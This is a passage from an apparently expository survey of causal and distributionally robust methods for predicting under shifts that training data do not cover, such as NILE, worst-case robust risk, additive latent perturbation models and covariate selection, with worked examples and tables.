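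Assumptions about the noise can also extend the range somewhat. *Engression* (2023) studies models in which noise enters the input before the nonlinear function acts on it, for example when a patient absorbs more or less than the recorded dose. Some patients at the highest recorded dose will then have absorbed more, and their outcomes contain information about the function beyond that dose. If the function is strictly monotone and the noise is symmetric, the method can extrapolate a limited distance outside the training support, whereas quantile regression can't.

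### Linear continuation in practice

Christiansen and colleagues use the assumption of linear continuation in a method called NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator), which estimates f from data on X, Y and Z when hidden confounding is present.

NILE takes the smallest and largest observed values of X as the edges of the range. It represents f between these edges as a weighted sum of splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. It extends f beyond each edge as a straight line that matches the curve's value and slope there. Identifying the weights requires at least as many instruments as splines, so NILE creates instruments by applying a second set of splines to Z. This is possible only if Z takes enough different values, and a label for two environments would have too few.

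The weights minimise the squared errors plus two penalties. One is λ times the squared size of the part of the errors that Z predicts, and the other penalises curvature. If Z predicts the errors, the fitted curve still contains some confounding. NILE therefore uses the smallest λ at which a statistical test no longer detects a relation between Z and the errors, and chooses the initial strength of the curvature penalty by cross-validation.

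If f is linear outside the range and the instruments are informative enough, the excess risk of an idealised version of NILE tends to zero as the sample grows (Proposition 5.1). The result also requires a limit on the mean square of the new inputs and at least one new environment that removes the confounding.

Christiansen and colleagues tested NILE on simulated data sets of 200 observations each. For each setting, they drew 100 random causal functions, all linear outside the inner 90% of the training inputs, and set X to fixed values inside and outside that range. They compared NILE with an ordinary regression that also extrapolated linearly, and with a nonparametric instrumental-variable method that had no rule for extrapolation. Without confounding, NILE gave practically the same results as the ordinary regression. With confounding, it had lower worst-case risk than either alternative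 for strong interventions, while the nonparametric method was slightly better inside the training range. When Z had no effect on X, NILE reduced to ordinary regression, which avoids highly variable estimates but does not remove the confounding.

These simulations satisfied the linear assumption by construction, so they test how well NILE estimates the curve, not whether linear continuation is realistic. Further simulations gave the causal functions random curvature of up to 4 in either direction outside the inner 90% of the inputs. The worst-case risk rose as the permitted curvature increased. For example, if f has a curvature of 4 beyond the largest observed input, a straight line is wrong by 0.5 at a distance of 0.5 past that input and by 2 at a distance of 1. The squared errors are 0.25 and 4, compared with a noise variance of 0.043 in these simulations.

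Linear continuation still did better than the alternatives when the curvature was strong, so it may be a sensible default when an analyst has to make a prediction. But a guarantee requires a reason to believe that the relation stays linear, such as knowledge of how the drug acts at higher doses. NILE is also practical mainly for a single input, because the number of splines grows so quickly with each added input that even a few make the computation burdensome.

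## What a bound on the unknown effect buys

The impossibility result allowed the causal coefficient of X2 to be any number, including −99, but analysts often know enough to narrow the range. A doctor may be confident that one unit of a drug changes a severity score by at most one point, without knowing whether the score rises or falls. Bounding the coefficient in this way also bounds the error after a shift in an uncovered direction, although the error bound grows with the size of the shift.

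### The worst-case robust risk

Kostin and colleagues assume that the vector of causal coefficients has length (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients) at most C. They define a predictor's *worst-case robust risk* as its largest risk across all anticipated shifts and all models that fit the training data and respect this bound. This quantity depends only on the training distributions, the anticipated shifts and C, whereas ordinary worst-case risk depends on the true model, which the analyst doesn't know.

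The training data determine β^S, the part of the causal coefficients that lies in S. The unknown remainder α is at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras its length is at most

C_ker = √(C² − |β^S|²).

In the two-input example, β^S is (1, 0). Choosing C = √2 gives C_ker = 1, so the causal coefficient of X2 can be anything from −1 to 1. Models A and B are at the two ends of this range.

Suppose the covered part of a future shift has a mean square of at most γM, where M is a matrix with its range in S, and the mean square along any new direction is at most γ′. For a predictor with weights b, the worst-case robust risk is then

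reference risk + γ(β^S − b)ᵀM(β^S − b) + γ′(C_ker + |Rᵀb|)².

The reference risk is the predictor's risk when nothing shifts. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the new directions, so |Rᵀb| is the length of the part of the predictor's weights in those directions. In the example, this length is the absolute value of the weight on X2.

To derive the formula, split the new shift into a covered part v_S and an uncovered part v_R. In the model with coefficients β^S + α, the prediction error is

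error without a shift + (β^S − b)·v_S + (α − b)·v_R.

All observationally equivalent models have the same error without a shift, so its mean square is the reference risk for every α. As in the proof for anchor regression, the shift terms add their own mean square to this risk. The covered part adds at most γ(β^S − b)ᵀM(β^S − b), which is the anchor regression penalty. The uncovered part adds at most γ′ times the squared length of α − b in the new directions. The maximum length is C_ker + |Rᵀb|, which occurs when α has length C_ker and points opposite to the predictor's weights. For example, if a predictor gives X2 a weight of 1, the least favourable coefficient is −1, and the gap between them is 2.

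### How the best achievable risk grows

If all future shifts lie in S, the best achievable risk levels off as they become stronger, because a predictor can use the causal weights there. Theorem 3.1 of Kostin and colleagues shows that when shifts occur in new directions, the best achievable risk grows at least in proportion to γ′. The square in the last term of the formula contains γ′C_ker², which doesn't depend on b, so no choice of weights can remove it. It comes from the movement of the outcome itself, which the predictor can't anticipate.

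The theorem also gives the best linear predictor for strong new shifts. Once γ′ passes a threshold, that predictor puts zero weight on the new directions. Its worst-case robust risk is then exactly γ′C_ker² plus the lowest risk that any such predictor can have under the covered shifts.

In the example the inputs can be treated separately, because their noises are independent. If b is the weight on X2, the part of the risk due to X2 is

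γ′(1 + |b|)² + (1 − b)².

The term (1 − b)² is the accuracy lost when there is no shift and b differs from the observed coefficient of 1. The minimum is at b = (1 − γ′)/(1 + γ′) when γ′ < 1, and at b = 0 when γ′ ≥ 1.

| Strength γ′ of the shift in X2 | Least squares and anchor regression (b = 1) | Abstaining (b = 0) | Best weight | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
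| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 400 | 101 | 0 | 101 |

The best weight reaches zero at a finite strength because the penalty has a kink at b = 0. Moving b slightly above zero lowers (1 − b)² by about 2b and raises the penalty by about 2γ′b, so once γ′ reaches 1, any nonzero weight increases the sum of the two.

The theorem's general threshold is 2 in this example. It equals the covariance between η2 and the outcome noise in the model where X2 has no effect (1 here), times one plus the ratio of the largest to the smallest input noise variance (a ratio of 1 here), divided by C_ker. Kostin and colleagues derive the threshold from an upper bound on a gradient, so abstaining is certainly optimal at that strength but can become optimal at a lower one.

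Suppose X1, whose shifts are covered in training, can shift with strength up to 99, and X2, whose shifts are absent from training, can shift with strength up to 4. The lowest worst-case robust risk is then about 6, with 0.9975 from X1 (including the outcome noise) and 5 from X2. Removing the limit on X1 would add only 0.0025, while doubling the limit on X2 would add 4.

The theorem compares only linear predictors, but a more flexible predictor could not do much better against strong shifts. Models A and B both satisfy C = √2, and after a fixed shift of 10 in X2, every predictor has a risk of at least 100 in at least one of them. Abstaining keeps the part of the risk due to X2 to at most 101, so a more flexible predictor could lower the worst-case risk by only a few units at most.

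A predictor can abstain in a direction without dropping an input. For the four hospitals whose uncovered direction was (1, 1, 0), abstaining means choosing weights on X1 and X2 that add up to zero. The predictor can still use X3 and the difference X1 − X2, which varied between those hospitals. If the analyst has good reason to believe that some uncovered directions will not shift, the optimal predictor still uses those directions to the extent that they help predict the outcome.

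### Why anchor regression doesn't help against new shifts

By Corollary 3.2, the worst-case robust risk equals the anchor regression objective plus γ′(C_ker + |Rᵀb|)². Anchor regression minimises the objective without the added term, so it does not penalise weights in the new directions. In the example, it gives X2 a weight of 1 for every γ, as least squares does. Both risks grow by 4 for each unit of γ′, while the risk of the abstaining predictor grows by 1.

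When the input noises are correlated, the anchor penalty changes the weight on X2, but only as a side effect. Suppose η1 and η2 have a correlation of 0.5. Least squares then gives X2 a weight of 0.86, and increasing γ raises it towards 1, which makes the predictor more vulnerable to a shift in X2. If the covariance between η1 and ξ is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the weight starts at 1.14 and falls towards 1. An analyst who expects only new shifts therefore has no general reason to prefer anchor regression to least squares.

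Kostin and colleagues obtain the same extra term for DRIG, and the causal regularization of Berarducci and colleagues has the same limitation.

The older methods are still reasonable choices when new shifts are very weak. At γ′ = 0.01 the best weight on X2 is 0.98, and using 1 instead performs almost as well. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that anchor regression is optimal in the limit as γ′ goes to zero, provided the analyst tunes it correctly to the covered shifts.

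### Estimating the predictor from data

The analyst supplies data from several environments, the strengths γ and γ′, C, and any knowledge of which directions may shift. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Estimate the covered subspace S from the inputs, and estimate β^S by fitting anchor regression with a very large γ and projecting its weights onto S. If the environments also differ in spread, DRIG replaces anchor regression.
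2. Split the anticipated shifts into a covered part, M, and new directions, R.
3. Calculate C_ker from C and the estimate of β^S.
4. For any candidate weights, add up the average squared error in the reference environment, the penalty along covered directions and the penalty along new ones.
5. Find the weights that minimise this sum.

The minimum estimates the lowest worst-case robust risk that any linear predictor could have. If that risk is too high for the hospital, another linear method won't help, and the hospital needs a stronger assumption or different data.

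Expanding the penalty along new directions shows how the fitting works:

γ′C_ker² + 2γ′C_ker|Rᵀb| + γ′|Rᵀb|².

The constant affects the guarantee but not the weights. The middle term produces complete abstention, because it resembles the penalty in the lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients exactly to zero. The squared term is a ridge penalty, which only shrinks weights. The sum is strictly convex when the inputs vary in every direction, so it has a single minimum.

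The version of the algorithm that Kostin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS uses a single strength for both covered and new directions, although their theorem allows two. Separate strengths are more practical, since a hospital may expect large changes in a familiar direction and only modest changes in a new one.

Kostin and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the optimal ones as the sample grows, if the estimates of M, R and β^S also converge. The subspace estimates converge when the environments differ only in their means and the analyst knows the dimension of S. The convergence of the β^S estimate rests on a conjecture in the anchor regression literature that, with unlimited γ, the method's weights converge to the correct values along S.

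### A simulation with the least favourable coefficients

Kostin and colleagues tested the method in the simulation mentioned earlier, in which seven environments covered six of 15 directions. One environment was unshifted, and the other six had random mean shifts of length 1.

The simulation used true coefficients that were as unhelpful as possible. It drew a random vector of length 10 and kept the part in S. It then replaced the rest with a vector pointing the opposite way from the weights that least squares would learn from the confounded noise, scaled so that the whole vector still had length 10. The replacement left the training distributions unchanged, so no method could detect it. The step from model A to model B is a special case of this replacement.

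In one set of tests, the new environment shifted only in covered directions, with γ between 0 and 10. The risk of least squares rose in proportion to γ, while the risks of anchor regression and the new method levelled off. In the other set, γ stayed at 40 and the inputs also shifted in two of the nine uncovered directions, with γ′ between 0 and 2. The risk of all three methods rose linearly, but much more steeply for least squares and anchor regression than for the new method, whose risk stayed close to the theoretical minimum.

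This confirms that the method can approach the best achievable risk with a finite sample. But the data followed the additive model exactly, and the method was given the correct value of γ′. The coefficients were also chosen to be the least favourable ones, so the size of the improvement doesn't indicate what to expect in a typical hospital. An experiment on gene knockouts is a more realistic test.

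### Choosing C

The training data can show that C is too small but not that it is large enough. In the example, β^S has length 1, so the data rule out C = 0.9. They are compatible with both C = 1.1 and C = 10, because these values differ only in how large a coefficient they allow on X2. Kostin and colleagues leave the choice of C to the practitioner, who should make it exceed the length of the true coefficients with high probability.

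The justification for the bound has to come from outside the training data, for example from randomised trials of the drug, its pharmacology, or the measured effects of similar drugs. The association between dose and outcome in the training hospitals isn't enough, because confounding can make a large effect look small.

The table shows what different choices of C imply in the example for a shift in X2 of strength 4. At this strength the optimal predictor abstains in every row, so the rows differ only in the risk the analyst would report. All figures are for the part of the risk due to X2.

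| C | Largest coefficient of X2 allowed, in either direction | Abstaining is optimal from γ′ = | Reported worst-case risk | Actual risk if model B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 1.84 | 5 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.95 | 0.10 | 397 | 5 |

Setting C too small therefore harms the guarantee more than it harms the predictor. With C = 1.1, the analyst would promise a risk of 1.84 when the actual risk could be 5. At a strength of 1, where the predictor isn't yet abstaining, the same mistake gives X2 a weight of 0.27 instead of 0. This raises the risk in model B only from 2 to 2.15, but the analyst would report 1.06. A very large C ensures that the guarantee holds, but a guaranteed risk of 397 is useless.

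A limit on the total length of the coefficients depends on the units of the inputs, as does the split into covered and uncovered parts. It also makes the range allowed for X2's coefficient depend on X1's. If the training data had shown a causal coefficient of 1.4 for X1 instead of 1, C = √2 would restrict X2's coefficient to ±0.2, although a strong effect of one drug is no evidence that another drug has a weak effect. It seems better to set C_ker directly, based on how large the effect of a shift in the new direction could be. Kostin and colleagues do this in their gene-knockout experiment, setting C_ker to 1.

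Abstaining is optimal because the limit treats positive and negative coefficients alike. Suppose the analyst instead assumes that confounding changes the observed coefficient of X2 by at most 0.5 in either direction, so that the causal coefficient lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The best weight is then 1 for every shift strength, the same as in least squares, and the part of the risk due to X2 is at most 0.25γ′. At strength 4 this bound is 1, compared with 5 for the abstaining predictor under the earlier assumption. For strong shifts, the best weight is close to the middle of the range of coefficients the analyst considers possible. An analyst who knows the likely sign of the effect should therefore use that knowledge rather than abstain by default.

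### Whether the worst case is too cautious

If no shift happens, abstaining by setting the weight on X2 to zero gives a risk of 1.81, compared with 0.81 for pooled least squares. Abstaining also does worse than least squares if the shift happens and model A is true, because it misses a change that least squares would have predicted correctly.

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how plausible the bad models are. Suppose A and B are the only candidates and X2 shifts with strength 4. Least squares has no risk from X2 in model A and a risk of 16 in model B, while abstaining adds a risk of 5 in both. Least squares therefore has the lower expected risk if model B's probability is below 31%. A hospital that considers B very unlikely and can tolerate an occasional large error has good reason to keep using X2.

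Kostin and colleagues defend the worst-case criterion for applications where safety or security is critical and someone may attack the system. An attacker could choose the most damaging shift, but nobody chooses a drug's causal effect to defeat a predictor. The case for guarding against the least favourable coefficient must therefore rest on ignorance of the effect and on how bad a large error would be. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, cite findings from psychology and neuroscience that many decision-makers have a low tolerance for uncertainty about probabilities. These findings explain the criterion's appeal but don't show that a hospital should adopt it.

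Minimising the largest regret is a less cautious alternative. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that minimising worst-case risk doesn't guarantee a uniformly small regret, and propose a method that does under suitable conditions. Their test distributions are reweightings of the training data, which excludes a shift of 10 in X2, but we can still apply the criterion to the example. Among linear predictors, a weight of 1/(1 + γ′) on X2 minimises the largest regret. At strength 0.5 this weight is 0.67, twice the weight that minimises worst-case risk. At strength 4 it is 0.2, which limits the regret to 3.2, compared with 5 for abstaining. At strength 100 it is 0.01, and the two criteria give nearly the same weight.

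The same calculation shows that the bound achieves little for the other kind of guarantee, which compares a predictor with the best one for the true model. At strength 4, every linear predictor has an excess of at least 3.2 in model A or model B. Assuming a limit on the coefficients bounds the error, but the analyst still can't get close to the error that someone who knew the drug's effect could achieve.

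Some of the caution comes from describing the possible shifts too loosely, for example as a ball around the training distribution. In an example from *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024), the ball has to become very large as the real shift grows, and the solution becomes increasingly conservative. Using the knowledge that only the inputs shifted avoids this problem. Similarly, in the additive model, restricting R to directions that could really shift keeps the predictor from abstaining in all the others.

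Knowledge of the causal structure can replace the limit on the coefficients. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) start from a diagram showing which variables affect which and where the environments may differ, then bound a classifier's worst-case error over all models compatible with the diagram and the data. In one of their examples, a classifier that is neither causal nor the best on the training data performs almost optimally in every environment. Choosing only between the causal predictor and least squares can therefore miss a better option.

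Experience with existing methods also gives the objection some support. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training often outperforms methods that use only relations that stay the same across environments. One reason is that the training data may not identify those relations. Another is that a predictor restricted to them can be weak in the environment where it is used.

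They also show that with a few labelled cases from the new environment, the goal becomes doing well in that environment, and protecting against all the others may reduce accuracy. In linear regression, the number of labelled cases needed to choose reliably among candidate predictors is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the gap in risk between the best candidate and the rest. After a shift of strength 4 in X2, the risks of least squares and abstaining differ by 5 in model A and by 11 in model B. These gaps are large compared with the risk of 0.81 before the shift, so outcomes from fairly few patients at the new hospital should be enough to choose between the two.

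## Assumptions and new data that bring an uncovered direction within reach

Limiting the size of an unknown effect makes the worst-case risk finite, but that risk still grows with the shift because the analyst doesn't know which way the outcome will move. A more specific assumption can resolve that uncertainty, and so can a new training environment in which someone shifts the data in the missing direction and records the outcome.

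### Combinations of earlier perturbations

Biologists who have knocked out genes one at a time often want to predict what knocking out two together would do. For this task von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, propose a model in which perturbations add up in a hidden space, even if their effects on the measurements do not:

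perturbed state = ordinary state + W a

measurements = f(perturbed state)

The label *a* lists the perturbations applied, so (1, 1, 0) means someone knocked out the first two of three genes. Each column of *W* is the shift in the hidden state that one perturbation causes. The decoder *f* turns hidden states into measurements. The analyst sees only the labels and the measurements.

A decoder from their simulations shows how adding changes in the hidden space differs from adding them in the measurements. It maps a hidden state (z1, z2) to e^z1 (cos z2, sin z2), so the state (0, 0) gives the measurements (1, 0). Raising z1 by 1 gives (2.72, 0), and raising z2 by 1 gives (0.54, 0.84). Raising both by 1 gives (1.47, 2.29), whereas adding the two separate changes in the measurements would give (2.26, 0.84).

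The theory assumes that the decoder is smooth and invertible, that the ordinary states are normally distributed, and that the analyst knows the dimension of the hidden space. The training perturbations must also be diverse enough that their hidden shifts, measured from a reference condition, span the whole hidden space. A two-dimensional space therefore needs at least two perturbations besides the reference. Under these conditions, the training data determine the hidden space and the training shifts up to a rotation or reflection.

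Theorem 4.7 turns this into a guarantee. If the difference between the new perturbation's label and the reference label is a linear combination of the differences between the training labels and the reference label, all models that fit the training data predict the same distribution of measurements for the new perturbation. If the outcome is one of those measurements, the analyst also knows how it relates to the inputs after the perturbation, and can calculate the best predictor.

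In the four-hospital example, hospital D's shift was the sum of the shifts in B and C. An analyst who knew that D had adopted both hospitals' protocols could have predicted its data without seeing any of it. The theorem extends this reasoning to measurements that respond nonlinearly.

In Example 4.9 of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the training data cover the hidden space but don't determine the effect of a new knockout. The space has two dimensions, and the three knockouts shift it by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The training data contain unperturbed cells and the first two knockouts. Their shifts span the plane, so the data determine the hidden space, and every possible shift lies in a covered direction. But the third knockout's label, (0, 0, 1), isn't a linear combination of the first two labels, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third column of W, which gives the third knockout's shift, never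 affects the training data, so it could be (1, 1), (−5, 2) or anything else. The analyst could work out the consequences of any given shift but doesn't know which shift the third knockout will cause.

An analyst can detect a failure of additivity if the training data include some combined perturbations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the hidden shifts remain identifiable even if they aren't additive, so the analyst can estimate the shifts for gene 1, gene 2 and both together, and check whether the combined shift is the sum of the other two. Passing this test for one pair doesn't establish additivity for another pair, whose genes may interact.

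With finite data, a model can get the hidden shift right and still predict the measurements wrongly. In one simulation, the model placed the new perturbation correctly in the hidden space, but mostly outside the region that the training cells occupied. The fitted decoder had no training data there, and its output didn't fully match the true measurements. The theorem avoids this problem because normally distributed hidden states reach every region given enough data.

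### Descriptions of an unseen perturbation

Prior knowledge about the genes can connect the third knockout to the other two. Suppose each gene has a numerical description, taken from the literature or from a model trained on other data, and that the hidden shift is a linear function of this description. Example 4.10 uses these descriptions:

| Gene | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
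| 3 | (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2) |

The third description equals the first plus 0.2 times the second, so the predicted shift is (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.2). The theorem again gives a unique distribution of measurements.

If the true shift were (1, 1), as in Example 4.9, the model with the decoder above would predict measurements around (2.66, 0.54) when the true ones are around (1.47, 2.29). The analyst couldn't detect this error from the training data, because some linear function of the descriptions fits the first two knockouts perfectly whatever the third one does. To test the model, the analyst could knock out a fourth gene whose description is also a combination of the first two, then compare the observed shift with the predicted one. But descriptions that work for the fourth gene might still omit whatever makes the third unusual.

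*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generalises this kind of argument. In its models, an attribute, such as a list of knockouts, selects a modulator, such as a hidden shift. The modulator sets the distribution of hidden concepts, and the concepts produce the observed features. The central quantity is the *attribute potential*, log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀), which measures how much more probable a concept value c is under attribute a than under a reference attribute a₀.

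If two such models give the same data for all the training attributes, an invertible transformation of the hidden space matches their potentials for those attributes. They also give the same data for a new attribute exactly when the same transformation matches their potentials for that attribute. In the model of von Kügelgen and colleagues, with hidden variances of 1, a perturbation with shift s has the potential s·c − |s|²/2. For a double knockout, s is the sum of two shifts that the training data determine, so the models still agree. For the third knockout, s is unknown, so the models may disagree.

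This criterion, together with arguments specific to each model, recovers Theorem 4.7 and several results about learning hidden causal variables. It helps an analyst find the assumption a prediction depends on, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

### Inputs that cannot affect the outcome

Sometimes the analyst knows that changing an input doesn't change the outcome, usually because the input is an effect of the outcome. For example, the volume of blood that the heart pumps per beat affects the pressure wave in an artery, but a change in the pressure sensor doesn't affect the heart. *Anti-causal domain generalization* (Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which the outcome and hidden variables produce the inputs, and each environment then adds to the inputs a shift that is independent of everything else.

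A shift v changes the prediction by b·v and doesn't change the outcome. The risk of a predictor with weights b is therefore

risk without a shift + E[(b·v)²].

In the additive model, the last term was E[((β − b)·v)²], and all the difficulty came from the unknown part of β. Here β, the vector of the inputs' causal coefficients, is assumed to be zero. The impossibility proof requires a second model in which the shift changes the outcome differently, and this assumption rules out every such model.

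Applied to both inputs of the two-input example, the assumption would be false, and the training data would show it. The mean outcome differs by 2 between the environments, whereas shifts that cannot reach the outcome would leave its distribution the same everywhere. The assumption could still hold for X2 alone. Suppose X2 is a blood marker of some hidden aspect of severity, and a new laboratory's device reads 10 units higher. The outcome doesn't respond to the device, so the causal coefficient k is 0. (X2 can't be a marker of the outcome itself, since it would then have moved when the shift in X1 moved Y.)

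With k = 0, a weight b on X2 and a shift of strength s contribute (1 − b)² + s b² to the risk. The best weight is 1/(1 + s), which makes the contribution s/(1 + s), below 1 at any strength. At strength 100, the best weight is about 0.01 and the contribution is 0.99, compared with 100 for the least-squares weight of 1. Both kinds of guarantee hold because the analyst knows the error and which linear predictor is best.

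None of this requires outcomes from environments in which X2 shifts, so hospitals that record only the inputs become useful. Saengkyongam and colleagues add a penalty to ordinary least squares:

average squared error in labelled environments + γ × bᵀVb.

V is the covariance matrix of the environments' input means, which the analyst can calculate from unlabelled data. The penalty is large if predictions change sharply along directions in which hospitals differ. If the mean of X2 has a variance of 4 across unlabelled hospitals, the penalty on its weight b is 4γb², and setting γ = 25 protects against shifts of strength 25 × 4 = 100. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the resulting weights minimise worst-case risk over shifts whose mean-square matrix exceeds the labelled average by at most γV. A second version of the method uses differences in the inputs' covariance matrices instead of differences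 in their means.

Strictly, the assumption gives a guarantee even in directions where no hospital has differed, because the risk formula holds for every v. The analyst could penalise all weights equally and be protected in every direction. The unlabelled hospitals show which directions vary in practice, so the analyst doesn't have to give up accuracy to guard against shifts that never happen.

Two experiments tested the method on real measurements. The task was to predict the brightness of one colour in a tunnel with coloured lights and six sensor readings, while the brightness of another colour differed between environments. The method's error was similar to or lower than that of every alternative, including anchor regression, and its advantage was largest when only three environments had labels. However, the held-out environment varied the same colour as the others, so the unlabelled data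 already covered the direction of its shift.

The other experiment predicted changes in the volume of blood pumped per heartbeat from arterial pressure in 128 patients, treating each patient as an environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues expected absolute volumes to violate the assumption, because age and stiff arteries affect both this volume and the pressure wave, so they first subtracted each patient's averages. The version based on covariances had lower average error than ordinary ridge regression for every number of labelled patients tried.

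For X2 in the example, the training data can't test the assumption, because k = 0, k = 1 and k = −1 all fit them equally well. If X2 is really a drug and model A is true, the weight of 0.01 gives a risk of about 100 after a shift of 10, while least squares gives 0.81. The analyst has to know how X2 arises, which is often easier for a laboratory reading than for a treatment.

### Bounds from a partly known causal graph

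An analyst who doesn't know how a shift affects the outcome may still know which mechanisms could differ in the new environment. The method in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* uses a causal diagram that marks these mechanisms to calculate a bound on a classifier's worst-case error.

The calculation is easiest to follow with one binary input X, a binary outcome Y and possible hidden confounding. The new environment shares the mechanism for Y with one of the two training environments and the mechanism for X with the other. Every patient has one of two values of X and one of four response types: Y is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Each environment can then be described by eight proportions, one for each combination of X value and response type.

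The proportions must reproduce the observed data in both training environments. The new environment must also have the same overall mix of response types as the training environment whose mechanism for Y it shares, and the same mix of X values as the other training environment. Within these limits, a linear programme finds the proportions that maximise the classifier's error. Predicting the opposite of X is wrong in about 10% of cases in one training environment and 5% in the other. In the new environment its error is at most 18%, and no other classifier has a lower worst-case error.

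Theorem 1 extends this method to any number of discrete variables and proves that the bound is tight, meaning that some model compatible with the diagram and the data reaches it. A tight bound can still be too high to be useful. The theorem also doesn't cover continuous outcomes, such as the one in models A and B. For those models, a diagram that allowed hidden confounding of X2 would leave the worst-case squared error infinite.

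For larger problems, neural networks replace the lists of proportions. The Causal Robust Optimization algorithm searches for the compatible environment in which the current classifier does worst, generates data from it, and retrains the classifier on all the bad environments found so far. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim tested it on images of digits whose colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The diagram allowed the role of colour to change. Ordinary training had a worst-case error of about 95%, because the classifier relied on colour and the relation between colour and label could reverse. The algorithm reached about 25%, the lowest possible. The comparison favours the algorithm, since only it received the diagram, but it shows how much the diagram helps when it is correct.

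The search itself is a weak point of the guarantee. If it misses the worst compatible environment, the reported figure is too low.

Training data can contradict some diagrams. For example, if a diagram implies that two training environments share a mechanism but their data show otherwise, no set of proportions meets all the constraints. The data can't be used to test whether the new environment shares a mechanism with the old ones. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, make the same point and then ask what follows from assuming only that the mechanism for the outcome stays the same, while allowing hidden confounders.

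Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give the example of a panel of people who answer moral questions. Suppose 60% of the answers to one question are "yes". It could be that 60% of those who answered judge actions only by their consequences and always say yes, while the rest always say no, or that everyone says yes with a probability of 60%. If only 10% of a new panel are consequentialists, the share of yes answers would be 10% in the first case and 60% in the second. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim narrow the possibilities by assuming that who is likely to answer a question and what such a person would say both depend in a simple way on a pretrained representation of the question. They then minimise the worst-case risk over the remaining possibilities.

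Their method was 76% accurate on coloured digits when the colour relation was reversed at test time, compared with around 10% for standard methods. It was merely competitive on two benchmarks of real images, where the assumption holds only approximately. Analysts can also use experiments from the training environments in such calculations, as *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) does to bound the effect of an action in a new environment.

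### Choosing a predictor from unlabelled inputs

A new hospital often has input data for its patients before it has any outcomes. This data generally can't show how a shift affects the outcome, but it can if the analyst already knows which kinds of shift are possible. Zuo and Wang (2026) use this idea in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* to choose a predictor's inputs for each environment.

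In their main example, the outcome has a hidden cause H and an observed cause C, and the analyst also sees a proxy P that carries information about H:

Y = H + C + noise

P = H − C + noise

H, C and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. Without any shift, the best predictor from C alone has a risk of 2, and the best predictor from C and P, 1.5C + 0.5P, has a risk of 1.5. If a new measuring device adds noise with variance 16 to P, the risk of the predictor that uses P rises to 5.5, while the risk of the one that uses only C stays at 2. This change is visible in the inputs, because the variance of P rises from 3 to 19. With these weights, it is better to drop P whenever its variance exceeds that of C by more than 4.

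Zuo and Wang's method learns such rules from training environments with outcomes. It fits one predictor for each set of inputs on the pooled data, then records how well each predictor does in each environment. A selector learns to choose among the predictors using summaries of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations. At a new hospital, the selector needs only these summaries.

Their Theorem 1 bounds how much worse the learned selector is than the best selector of the same type, and the bound shrinks as the numbers of environments and observations grow. The theorem assumes that the new environment is drawn at random from the same population as the training environments, and it concerns the average risk over that population, so it gives no guarantee for a kind of shift that the population doesn't contain.

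Different shifts can also change the inputs in the same way. Suppose the extra variance of 16 comes from H instead of the measuring device. The distribution of C and P is the same in both cases, but the better predictor is different.

| Origin of the extra variance in P | Risk using C only | Risk using C and P |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause H | 18 | 5.5 |
| Measuring device | 2 | 5.5 |

As with models A and B, no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both cases. Proposition 1 of Zuo and Wang states when this problem doesn't arise in linear models: any two shifts that change the means or covariances of the inputs in the same way must also have the same effect on the mean of the outcome or its covariances with the inputs. Training data can expose a violation of this condition if both shifts occurred in environments with recorded outcomes. If one never occurred, the analyst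 has to rule it out on other grounds.

Choosing inputs this way brought modest gains in practice. Zuo and Wang predicted bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Their method had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares and 30.4 for a more flexible method that adjusts every coefficient to the day's weather.

That flexibility was harmful in a second application, predicting incomes in US states. When both methods used a fixed set of summaries, the flexible one had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, whose summaries lay far outside the range of the training states. The error was 0.89 for selecting inputs and 0.78 for least squares. A selector can't do worse than the worst of the fixed predictors it chooses from.

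### Collecting data that move the missing direction

The most reliable remedy is to add a training environment in which X2 shifts and to record the outcomes there. This extends the covered subspace S and lets us estimate the causal coefficient instead of guessing it. We can use the formulas of Kostin and colleagues to calculate how much such an environment would help before collecting the data.

Suppose the coefficient k of X2 lies between −1 and 1 and the anticipated shift has strength 100. Without new data, the best linear predictor abstains, and X2 contributes up to 101 to the worst-case risk. If an experiment determines k, the lowest possible contribution is (1 − k)² × 100/101, which is 0 in model A and 3.96 in model B. The analyst therefore knows before the experiment that enough data will reduce the contribution from 101 to less than 4.

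When several directions are uncovered, the same calculation can rank them. With a separate limit on each coefficient, the unavoidable part of the risk in a direction is the strength of the anticipated shift times the square of the largest possible coefficient. Suppose a third input X3 is also uncovered:

| Input | Anticipated strength | Largest coefficient | Unavoidable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
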